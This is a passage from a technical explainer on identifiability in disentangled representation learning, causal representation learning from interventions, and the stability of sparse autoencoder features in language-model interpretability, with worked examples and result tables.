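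This matters more because Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the training objective consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked well on one set of images also didn't help much on another. A setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the metric was different as well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this research, adds that the metrics sometimes differ on which representations are disentangled.

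Stronger regularisation generally made the randomly drawn coordinates less correlated, which was the direct aim of the methods' objectives. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods stronger regularisation made the means more correlated.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for later tasks. They compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000, and higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with faster learning. This is weak evidence against the claim, because few of the models were well disentangled and the only task was to predict the factors. The experiments are stronger evidence that someone with unlabelled data and a VAE can't know whether a given run has found the factors.

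### Extra information that rules out the rotation

One remedy is to collect data in which the true factors behave differently from their rotated versions. Suppose each image is dated, and colour varies more on some days than on others. On the first day, colour and size both have variance 1, and u and v are independent. On the second day, colour has variance 4, so the covariance of u and v is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and only the true factors, colour and size, are still independent.

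The date is an auxiliary label, and time can also serve as one when the distribution of the factors drifts. The method assumes that the factors are independent once the label is known, and that the label changes their distributions in enough different ways. Ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires data from more than two days. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) surveys earlier results and gives the usual requirement as 2n + 1 distributions for n factors, or 21 for ten.

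Pairs of images can replace the labels. If two images differ only in colour, one coordinate differs in (colour, size), but both differ in (u, v). Locatello and another group of colleagues turned this into a training method in 2020. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) describes and tests it. The method encodes both images, averages the coordinates that hardly differ so that both images have the same values there, and trains the decoder to reconstruct both images. Nobody has to say which factor changed, but some factors must have stayed the same, as they might between neighbouring frames in a video of a robot arm.

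Sparse decoding needs neither labels nor paired examples. It assumes that each observed value, such as a pixel, depends on only a few factors, so coordinates that mix the true factors would usually need more links to the pixels than the factors themselves. Moran and colleagues proved in 2021 that VAEs with sparse decoders can identify the factors under certain conditions. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that only a few features are active on any one input.

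### Restrictions on how factors act

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, develop a general theory of such restrictions. They define each factor by how it affects the observation, regardless of the factor's probability distribution. Their main tool is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each observed number and a column for each coordinate of the factors. Each entry is the rate at which that number changes with that coordinate.

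Their strictest condition, Type D, requires different factors to act on disjoint sets of observed numbers, so in an image each factor would have its own pixels. Suppose the true factors meet this condition and none of them divides into smaller parts that also meet it. If the learned representation has the same number of factors and meets the condition too, then each learned factor corresponds to one true factor, at least for small changes. A true factor that affected two learned factors would have to consist of two parts acting on separate pixels, which the assumptions exclude. With some further conditions on the shape of the space of factors, the correspondence also holds for large changes.

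Type M allows overlap as long as neither set of pixels contains the other. It needs extra conditions, among them that the learned Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true one. Type S requires the true factors to give a sparser Jacobian than any mixture of them would. For example, suppose factor 1 moves the observed numbers 1, 2 and 3, and factor 2 moves the numbers 3, 4 and 5:

| Observed number | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1 − factor 2 |
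|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two true columns have six nonzero entries. Replacing the first with the difference gives seven, even though the effects on number 3 cancel, so the true factors are the sparsest choice. If factor 2 instead affected numbers 2, 3 and 4, the difference would affect only 1 and 4. The columns for the difference and factor 2 would then have five nonzero entries in total, one fewer than the true columns, so a search for the sparsest columns would return the mixture. Matthes and colleagues show that when each factor is a single number, Type S can fail only if more than half of the affected pixels overlap.

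Type H₂ requires the effects of different factors to add up, so that the observation is a sum of separate contributions:

g(s) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + …

Higher versions, Type Hₙ, allow more interaction between factors but require higher-order derivatives, which are impractical to compute. All versions also need the generator to be nonlinear enough for the contributions to be distinguished.

Ordinary photographs break many of these conditions. Type D and, in most cases, Type H₂ rule out shadows, reflections, transparency and objects that partly hide one another. Type M tolerates some of these, but fails when an object is visible only through its reflection. Type S is quite permissive but intractable to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues instead trained autoencoders with a penalty on observed numbers that depend on more than one factor. This worked on artificial data with two, three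 or five factors when the overlap was small, but training got stuck on poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

The theory also recovers factors only as groups of coordinates. If a factor is a whole object, its position, shape and colour can remain mixed, so a graph of such factors would have objects as its nodes. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) studies what can still be recovered when the assumed structure is wrong. Its approximate guarantee also covers only groups, and it leaves single coordinates to future work.

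### Factors that depend on one another

Since mechanistic independence doesn't involve probabilities, the factors may be correlated. Methods that assume statistical independence can give the wrong answer in that case. Träuble and colleagues use the example of foot length and height. Scale both to variance 1 and let their correlation be 0.8. The same rotation as before gives

overall size = (height + foot)/√2, with variance 1.8

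relative height = (height − foot)/√2, with variance 0.2

Overall size and relative height have zero covariance. If height and foot length are jointly normal, overall size and relative height are also independent, and after rescaling they match the prior of a VAE exactly. Height and foot length don't match it because they are correlated. A model that kept them on separate coordinates, with an independent prior, would often generate short people with very large feet, who are rare in the data. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a model with an independent prior can fit data with dependent factors perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

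They then trained 4,260 models, many of them on images in which they had made two factors correlated. When the correlation was strong, the models typically learned one coordinate along the main trend and another across it, much like overall size and relative height. In one data set, the correlated factors were an object's size and the angle of view. The entanglement score for this pair was 0.38 at the strongest correlation, compared with 0.08 without correlation and about 0.09 for other pairs of factors. The usual scores, computed over all the factors together, did not reveal this entanglement.

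Still, one of the entangled models accurately reconstructed combinations of size and angle that it had never seen, which suggests that good performance on new combinations is poor evidence of separate factors. Träuble and colleagues could undo much of the entanglement, using labels for only 100 images to lower the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data.

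Demanding independence has another drawback for anyone who wants a causal graph. Suppose that height affects foot length:

foot = 0.8 × height + other causes

A representation with independent coordinates could contain height and the other causes of foot length, but not both height and foot length, because those two are statistically dependent. It therefore can't represent the arrow between them. Causal representation learning tries to recover dependent variables like these, along with the DAG that connects them.

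### What interventions make recoverable

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that pairs of observations from before and after an intervention can be enough to recover the causal variables and their graph, up to relabelling the variables and rescaling each one, possibly nonlinearly. Each intervention replaces the value of one variable, or of none, and nobody records which.

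The assumptions are strong. The variables must be real numbers, and the observation must determine all of them. Every variable must be the target of some interventions. Each intervention must set its target at random, independently of the target's parents, and leave the outside inputs to all other variables unchanged.

The proof begins by counting the free numbers in a pair. With n variables, a pair from an intervention on one variable has n + 1 free numbers, the n original values and one new value. Interventions on different variables therefore produce pairs on different surfaces. Two models that fit the data must have the same surfaces, so each intervention in one model corresponds to an intervention in the other. The target's new value is independent of the old state. If a learned variable mixed the target with something else, its new value would still depend on the old state, so the mixture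 can't fit the data.

An intervention on one variable can change many others, just as changing someone's height would also change their foot length. This makes the variables harder to find than in Locatello's pairs. Brehmer and colleagues solved this by first learning the outside inputs to the variables, because an intervention changes only the target variable's input. Another part of the model converts these inputs into the variables, and the graph is implicit in this conversion. They had also tried learning an explicit graph, but training often settled on a wrong one because the variables and the graph are each hard to find without the other.

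The baseline was a VAE that used the same pairs but assumed independent factors. Graph error is the number of differences between the learned and true graphs.

| Data | Disentanglement, causal model | Disentanglement, independent factors | Graph errors, causal model | Graph errors, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstract variables | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Images of objects under a spotlight | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.67 |
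| Robot arm and lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0 | 5 |

Both models identified the intervention targets about equally well, so the assumption of independence probably explains the difference. In the robot images, an arm can press buttons that switch on lights, and those lights can switch on others. When Brehmer and colleagues changed only the arm's coordinate and decoded the result, the arm moved but the lights did not change. When they treated the change as an intervention and let its effects follow the graph, the lights could also come on.

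The method worked reliably with up to about ten variables and worse with more. It also worked less well when the lights could only be on or off, which violates its assumption that variables are real-valued. Brehmer and colleagues described the setting as far from practical.

Li and colleagues don't require the pairs and allow messier data from several environments. In their example, hospitals in two countries record the brain activity of epilepsy patients. Sleep affects how well a drug works, the drug affects seizures, and the patients' social and economic circumstances influence both their sleep and their treatment. Most earlier results assume there are no such hidden common causes. Patients in the two countries also sleep different amounts, and some of the data come from interventions on the treatment.

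A researcher who wants to know how the drug alters brain activity needs to separate it from sleep, but perhaps not from seizures. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether one chosen set of variables can be separated from another. They count the first set as separable if its learned versions don't depend on the second set in any model that fits the graph and the data. Their algorithm works out which separations are possible for any combination of environments and interventions, whereas many earlier results require an intervention on every variable. However, the researcher must supply the causal graph of the hidden variables in advance, so the algorithm can't help discover it.

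There may also be more than one correct list of variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation with just temperature and current therefore contains the same information as one with all four. Brehmer and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the four-variable list, because it requires every variable to have its own outside input. Which list is better depends on what someone needs it for, so it can't be determined from the representation alone.

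## How disentanglement relates to mechanistic interpretability

Disentanglement researchers train new representations, while mechanistic interpretability researchers usually study networks already trained for another purpose. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) connected the two by suggesting that ordinary training may produce partly disentangled representations even when disentanglement isn't a training goal. If so, one way to understand a network is to find its disentangled parts and identify the factors they represent.

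### Scoring and rotating the units of a classifier

Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit of a convolutional network, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then compared the regions above that level with the labelled regions for each concept, using the ratio

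IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" was above 0.04. This is lenient, since two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass. Other thresholds gave different numbers of detectors but ranked the networks in the same order. When a unit matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so a polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars could still count as a car detector. A layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

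Human raters also judged the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns.

Earlier research had found that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of that last layer, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied their activations f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation before doing anything else:

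g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x))

The outputs are therefore identical, but the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations did less damage.

Rotation is also why unsupervised disentanglement can't be guaranteed. In AlexNet, however, the original axes were far more interpretable than random ones, so something must have favoured them. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture favours, for example through ReLU, a "privileged basis". They describe disentanglement research as an attempt to impose such a basis on generative models, whose latent spaces often lack one.

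Many of the units could still respond to several things, even with five times as many detectors as a random rotation. The score also misses any unit whose concept nobody labelled.

### Did superposition rename an old problem?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued that researchers studying polysemanticity and superposition had largely renamed the older problem of entanglement. Bengio and colleagues had written about entangled representations in 2012, and Arora and colleagues had used the word "superposition" in 2016 to describe the embeddings of words with several meanings. Casper thought Olah and colleagues had barely engaged with the literature on entanglement when they wrote about polysemantic neurons. Most of that literature was about autoencoders, but he didn't see why this mattered, because an encoder can also supply features to a classifier.

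Casper's main worry was that the new vocabulary isolated researchers from useful methods. For example, Anthropic researchers proposed an activation function in 2022 that makes the neurons in a layer compete with one another. Casper pointed out that inhibition between neurons was an old remedy for entanglement, and that AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012.

Superposition and neurons with several meanings are old ideas. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion of superposition to early work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) finds the possibility of such neurons in a 1981 text by Hinton.

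Several people disagreed with Casper about whether the renaming did any harm. One reply was that research groups often study the same thing under different names, and that each name can make people notice something they would miss under the other. On this view, a charge of duplication requires an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments, not just one with a similar general concept. Another reply was that a new framing can help people notice consequences of what they already know. Casper agreed that this sometimes happens but saw no benefit here, and said the difference in terminology had confused him.

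Casper's case is stronger for polysemanticity than for superposition. A polysemantic neuron is close to what disentanglement researchers would call an entangled coordinate, and a rotation can sometimes separate its features. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can separate them all, and a method that works for entanglement may fail.

The older vocabulary could also be confusing, because neuroscientists have called two different kinds of representation "distributed". Elhage and colleagues give the example of sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. Eight neurons could represent them, one for each shape and one for each colour. Four neurons could also represent them with a binary code, since 2⁴ = 16, although a neuron in such a code need not mean anything by itself.

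The isolation has probably lessened since then. Casper is one of many co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

Elhage and colleagues discussed disentanglement in 2022 and suspected that superposition is a major reason it is so difficult. Disentanglement research often assumes that a few important variables explain the data. If thousands of rare features also each matter slightly, a generative model would do better to store them in superposition than to leave them out.

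Elhage and colleagues added that the normal distribution that many generative models assume may even force superposition on them. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values, and it is 3 for a normal variable. A feature that is 1 on 0.5% of inputs, −1 on another 0.5%, and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 100, but the sum of 1,000 independent features of this kind has a kurtosis of about 3.1. A coordinate that mixes many sparse features therefore fits a normal prior much better than a coordinate that contains only one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

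### Training a representation or explaining one

Researchers who want a disentangled representation can change the training objective, the architecture or the data until the factors separate, but those explaining a finished language model have to take it as it is. Elhage and colleagues note that working on a finished model can't harm its performance. But researchers then have to guess how many features there are, and they can't rely on training to separate them. Interference between features makes a network perform worse, so training discourages overlap, but whatever overlap remains afterwards is fixed. The scale is also daunting. Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, from which researchers might have to extract a thousand times as many features as there are neurons.

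The two tasks are alike in that researchers train a sparse autoencoder from scratch, as they do a disentanglement model, but on a network's activations instead of images. Questions of identifiability therefore apply directly to sparse autoencoders. Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models and found that a good value of the training objective doesn't show that a run has found the right factors, and this lesson applies to sparse autoencoders too.

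Methods that learn from pairs of observations should carry over especially well, because researchers can run a network on as many pairs of slightly different inputs as they like. *Understanding Language Models 1* compares mechanistic interpretability to causal discovery in a system whose mechanisms are already known, since the transformer's computation graph is given. Causal representation learning has to identify its variables without that advantage. Researchers can also intervene inside a network, but the theorems about interventions require each intervention to change a single variable. Overwriting a polysemantic neuron changes several features at once, so it doesn't produce the kind of pair the theorems need.

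Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then extracting its features. Elhage and colleagues expect that a small reduction would barely increase the loss. A trained model should be near the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect on the loss.

### More features than dimensions

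The usual disentanglement benchmarks have around five to ten factors, and the models trained on them have at least as many coordinates. Language models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observe that these models contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

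Several theorems about disentanglement do not apply when there are more features than dimensions. Brehmer and colleagues, for example, require the observation to determine all the variables. With more features than dimensions, a linear map sends many different lists of feature values to the same activations, so the activations cannot determine the feature values without further knowledge about the features.

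Knowing that few features are active at once can be enough. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a list of n numbers, at most k of them nonzero, from m linear measurements. The number of measurements must be at least on the order of

m = k × ln(n/k)

Ignoring constants, a layer needs 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920, dimensions to hold a million features with 100 of them active, so a thousand dimensions could be enough.

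If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, the number of active features grows with the total number of features, and the requirement becomes m = n × p × ln(1/p). This allows about 22 features per dimension when each is active 1% of the time, and about 1,090 when each is active 0.01% of the time. Elhage and colleagues treat such bounds as upper limits on superposition in their toy networks, which have much weaker means of recovering features than compressed sensing does. The bounds also assume that the directions of the features are known, whereas a researcher with only the activations has to find them first.

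Scores also become less reliable. With 100 samples, the MCC of random coordinates rises from about 0.37 for 1,000 coordinates to 0.53 for a million.

### Independence and sparsity

β-VAE relies on independence and sparse autoencoders on sparsity, which can distinguish between rotations that independence can't. Suppose two features are each present on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. On separate coordinates, they produce an average of 0.02 active coordinates per input. After a rotation by 45 degrees, either feature activates both coordinates, so the average rises to about 0.04. A search for the sparsest description would find the original axes. If the features were normal variables with equal variance, every rotation would look the same.

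The example also relies on the features adding up linearly. *Understanding Language Models 1* calls linearity a useful modelling assumption and warns that the model's real causal variables may lie on a curved surface. A flexible enough decoder could compensate for some mixing of the features, so the theorem by Locatello and colleagues is still a reason to keep decoders simple.

Dependent features are a problem under either assumption. Suppose again that two features are each present on 1% of inputs, but that they now occur together on 0.9%. Separate coordinates still give an average of 0.02 active per input. A dictionary with one entry for "both", one for "only the first" and one for "only the second" gives 0.009 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.011. The main feature in this sparser description is a combination of the two, much as VAEs combined height and foot length into overall size.

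### Factors of the world and variables of the model

Disentanglement researchers usually know the true factors, but nobody knows them for a language model. Scores that compare coordinates with the true factors are therefore of little use unless someone supplies a list of concepts, as Bau and colleagues did. Even then, a match doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. A unit could respond to snow without affecting whether the network labels a photograph as a ski slope. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a model without superposition, even one that performs badly, might provide ground truth for research on ordinary models.

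Interventions transfer more easily between the two fields. *Understanding Language Models 1* matches features to causal variables, circuits to causal graphs, and ablations to Pearl's "do". But researchers in the two fields can still disagree about which variables are correct. If a network estimates the colour of a wall incorrectly because of the lighting, a disentanglement researcher would want a coordinate for the true colour, while someone explaining the network would want the mistaken estimate, because the later layers use it.

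### Circuits inside variational autoencoders

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, applied the tools of circuit research to models from the disentanglement literature. They trained six kinds of VAE on five image datasets with three random seeds, which gave 90 models with ten coordinates each. They altered the input images, the coordinates and the activations of inner layers, and measured the effects. Their main measure, causal effect strength, is the average squared change in the reconstruction when a coordinate moves through values from −3 to 3.

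The table gives the difference that β-VAE made compared with an ordinary VAE. Disentanglement is Eastwood and Williams's score.

| Dataset | Factors | Change in disentanglement | Change in effect strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (white shapes) | 5 | +0.205 | −3.2 |
| 3DShapes (coloured objects) | 6 | +0.136 | −4.0 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 7 | −0.151 | −2.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | −0.012 | −1.0 |
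| SmallNORB (toys) | 5 | −0.045 | −1.0 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that disentanglement trades off against the strength of effects. The evidence is strong on dSprites and 3DShapes, where the correlations between the two measures across kinds of VAE were −0.95 and −0.98. On CelebA and SmallNORB the correlations were positive and not significant, and on MPI3D the disentanglement score was infinite for some models.

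They attribute β-VAE's failures to a shortage of capacity. Its penalty shuts down some coordinates, which is harmless if there are spare ones. But β-VAE also did worse on SmallNORB, which has only five factors, so a shortage of capacity can't be the whole explanation. Shutting down coordinates can't fully explain its success either, because all ten still had a measurable effect on dSprites, where β-VAE helped most.

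Where in the network the factors separate matters more for drawing a causal graph. Roy and colleagues changed one factor at a time and checked whether different factors affected different neurons, a property they call modularity. On 3DShapes, modularity was close to zero in most of the convolutional layers. In the layer that outputs the coordinates, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.80 across the five kinds of VAE with continuous coordinates. A VAE can therefore have fairly separate coordinates in the middle but mixed neurons almost everywhere else, so a graph of the whole network would still require extracting features from the other layers.

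But the measures don't always agree. On dSprites, β-VAE had the best disentanglement score but a modularity of only 0.001. By a measure based on the coordinates' effects, every unit in every model was monosemantic, meaning it stood for one thing. A preliminary version of the study measured how activations responded instead, and found that 27–59% of units were monosemantic. The ordinary VAE's disentanglement score on dSprites was 0.10, so the effect-based measure is probably failing to detect mixing in its units.

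Interventions also need to suit the representation. One of the six models, VQ-VAE, replaces each encoded vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Small changes to a vector usually had no effect because the nearest entry stayed the same, although the model reconstructed images well.

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested whether such findings hold for tabular data. They trained 75 models of five kinds on dSprites and four tabular datasets covering incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine. They also corrected the measure of effect strength by scaling each change to the coordinate's own spread. Without this scaling, if a coordinate normally varies by only 0.1, moving it from −3 to 3 takes it far outside its usual range and exaggerates its influence about tenfold.

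| Model | Effect strength, tables | Effect strength, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.135 | 0.168 |
| β-VAE | 0.043 | 0.133 |

On the income data, β-VAE's effect strength was 0.0003, about 1/260 of the ordinary VAE's, and its reconstruction error was twice as high. It had almost stopped using its coordinates. Across all 75 models, effect strength correlated at −0.886 with reconstruction error, so effect strength may mostly measure how well a model reconstructs its input. Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is a symptom of the capacity shortage. They add that three kinds of VAE with similar errors on the credit data still had different effect strengths (0.157, 0.160 and 0.183), but these differences are small.

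Average modularity was 0.092 on the tables, about a quarter lower than the 0.125 on dSprites, although the paper's abstract puts the gap at roughly 50%. To calculate modularity for a table, the researchers had to sort its columns into meaningful groups, such as education and employment. Across all 75 models, meaningful groups gave an average of 0.099 and random groups gave 0.080, so most of the score did not depend on what the groups meant. Neither modularity nor the disentanglement scores significantly predicted how well a simple classifier could use the coordinates.

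The group also tried to measure how much of each effect passes through each layer of the encoder by freezing one layer at a time at its original activations. The result was close to 100% for every layer, because these encoders have a single path from input to coordinates and freezing any whole layer blocks it. Finding more specific paths would require intervening on individual units or features within a layer.

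## Extracting separate features from a trained network

Before anyone can intervene on individual features within a layer, they have to find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of feature values f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

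x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Researchers usually fix the length of every column at 1, so that a feature's value alone gives its strength. Dictionaries are large. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192 features for a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

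With so many features, infinitely many lists would reproduce x exactly, so training has to favour lists that are mostly zero. The L1 version adds a penalty on the total of the feature values:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The TopK version's encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, with no penalty.

The three features in a plane from the first section have directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If an SAE's encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no biases, the encoder gives the same readings as before. They are correct for A alone, but when A and B are both present and x is (0.5, 0.87), they are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder turns these values into (0.25, 0.43), which is half of x. The values (1, 1, 0) would rebuild x perfectly, but no choice of weights and biases lets this kind of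 encoder give the right values for each feature alone and each pair. An SAE can therefore have the right dictionary and still output the wrong features or the wrong strengths.

The L1 penalty distorts the values further. If only A is present and its feature has value a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, this gives 0.9 instead of the correct value of 1. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a toy network by keeping each SAE's choice of active features and re-optimising their values. The L1 version's values rose by 22.5% on average, while the TopK version's hardly changed. But TopK allows the same number of features for simple and complicated inputs, and a feature that never reaches the top k gets no training signal, so training usually includes an extra term to revive such "dead" features.

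### One concept, several features

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a general feature often splits into several more specific ones. Because of this feature splitting, the number of nodes in a graph depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary as well as on the network. An SAE may also represent a concept by combining several features. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives the example of an SAE that could represent "Einstein" as a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

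Sometimes a general feature fails to activate on an input it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead, which researchers call feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The L1 penalty encourages this. Suppose that "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the network adds them together. Two separate features have a total value of 2, while a single feature pointing along the sum needs a value of only √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is smaller. The "starts with L" feature then excludes "lion", even though the network's own representation may not.

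Splitting also complicates interventions. Ablating one of several features that carry the same concept leaves the others in place, so the effect looks smaller than the concept's real influence (*Many Are My Names*, 2026). That study instead used steering, which pushes the activations along a feature's direction.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, with different random seeds. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

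With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another SAE had a similarity to it of just 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a list of the features the model truly uses.

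Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think this is too pessimistic. They want researchers to treat agreement between runs as a goal and report it routinely. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE, nobody can replicate a circuit that includes it, and researchers have to label the features again. They measured agreement with the MCC, using cosine similarities between directions instead of correlations, and reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

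An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with many poor matches, so it doesn't contradict the 42%. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and activations from a different part of the model, and they had selected the settings that gave the most agreement. They found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite at equal sparsity. Neither ranking is likely to hold for all settings.

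Training runs can disagree with each other even when the features they find are mostly correct. Song and colleagues made synthetic data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. The dictionaries scored 0.95 when compared with the true features but only 0.77 when compared with each other, because the surplus entries can duplicate the true features in different ways. With 800 true features and only 80 entries, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

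A language model is probably closer to the second case, and rare features are reproduced least reliably. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched features was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore be among the hardest to reproduce.

Lim and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on k. They trained three SAEs for each value of k and called a feature stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. One possible reason is that the layer has only 512 dimensions. By the compressed sensing estimate in the previous section, ignoring constants, recovering k active features out of 8,192 takes k × ln(8,192/k) dimensions, which is about 310, 530 and 890 for the three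 settings.

Lim and colleagues also predicted from a single run which features would be stable. A simple classifier using six statistics for each feature ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking only by how often each feature was active. The best single statistic was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary pointed in its direction. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Matched features mostly activated on the same tokens, so the matches weren't just nearby directions in a crowded region.

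### Conditions for a unique answer

Sparsity can determine the dictionary under ideal conditions. One such condition is that two different lists of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same activations. Song and colleagues cite a theorem that if two dictionaries both meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, they must be identical up to order and scale. The triangle of features meets the condition for k = 1, but not for k = 2 if negative values are allowed, because A + B = −C.

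The theorem uses k × (n choose k)² examples for n features with k active at a time. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples, though 50,000 random examples were enough for a TopK SAE to match the true features with a score of 0.97. For 16,384 features with 40 active, the formula gives more than 10²⁴⁰ examples. The theorem therefore shows that a unique answer can exist, but it gives little assurance about an SAE trained on a real model.

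Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and yet activate different features on the same input. They therefore ask for agreement on both the dictionary and the feature values. Their main condition is that for a list of values z and a dictionary D,

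(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with δ small, which means that features active together must be nearly perpendicular. In the triangle, z = (1, 1, 0) has a squared length of 2, but Dz has a squared length of 1, so δ is at least 0.5. Nobody could check every combination of features in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that arise from merging the active features of two actual inputs.

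The reconstruction error must also be low on almost every input. Features must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their values must vary enough. Under these conditions, two runs yield the same features up to order and sign, with an error that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. They first let features take negative values, so that one entry can represent both ends of a direction. Next they penalised overlap between features that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the encoder with one that makes five passes. In the triangle example, a second pass can encode what the first reconstruction missed, which raises the values for A and B from 0.5 to 0.75. A third pass raises them to 0.875, closer to the correct value of 1.

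The table gives the agreement between runs. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, synthetic data | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.813 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.873 |
| With the penalty too | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.933 | 0.858 |
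| With five passes too | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.999 | 0.797 |

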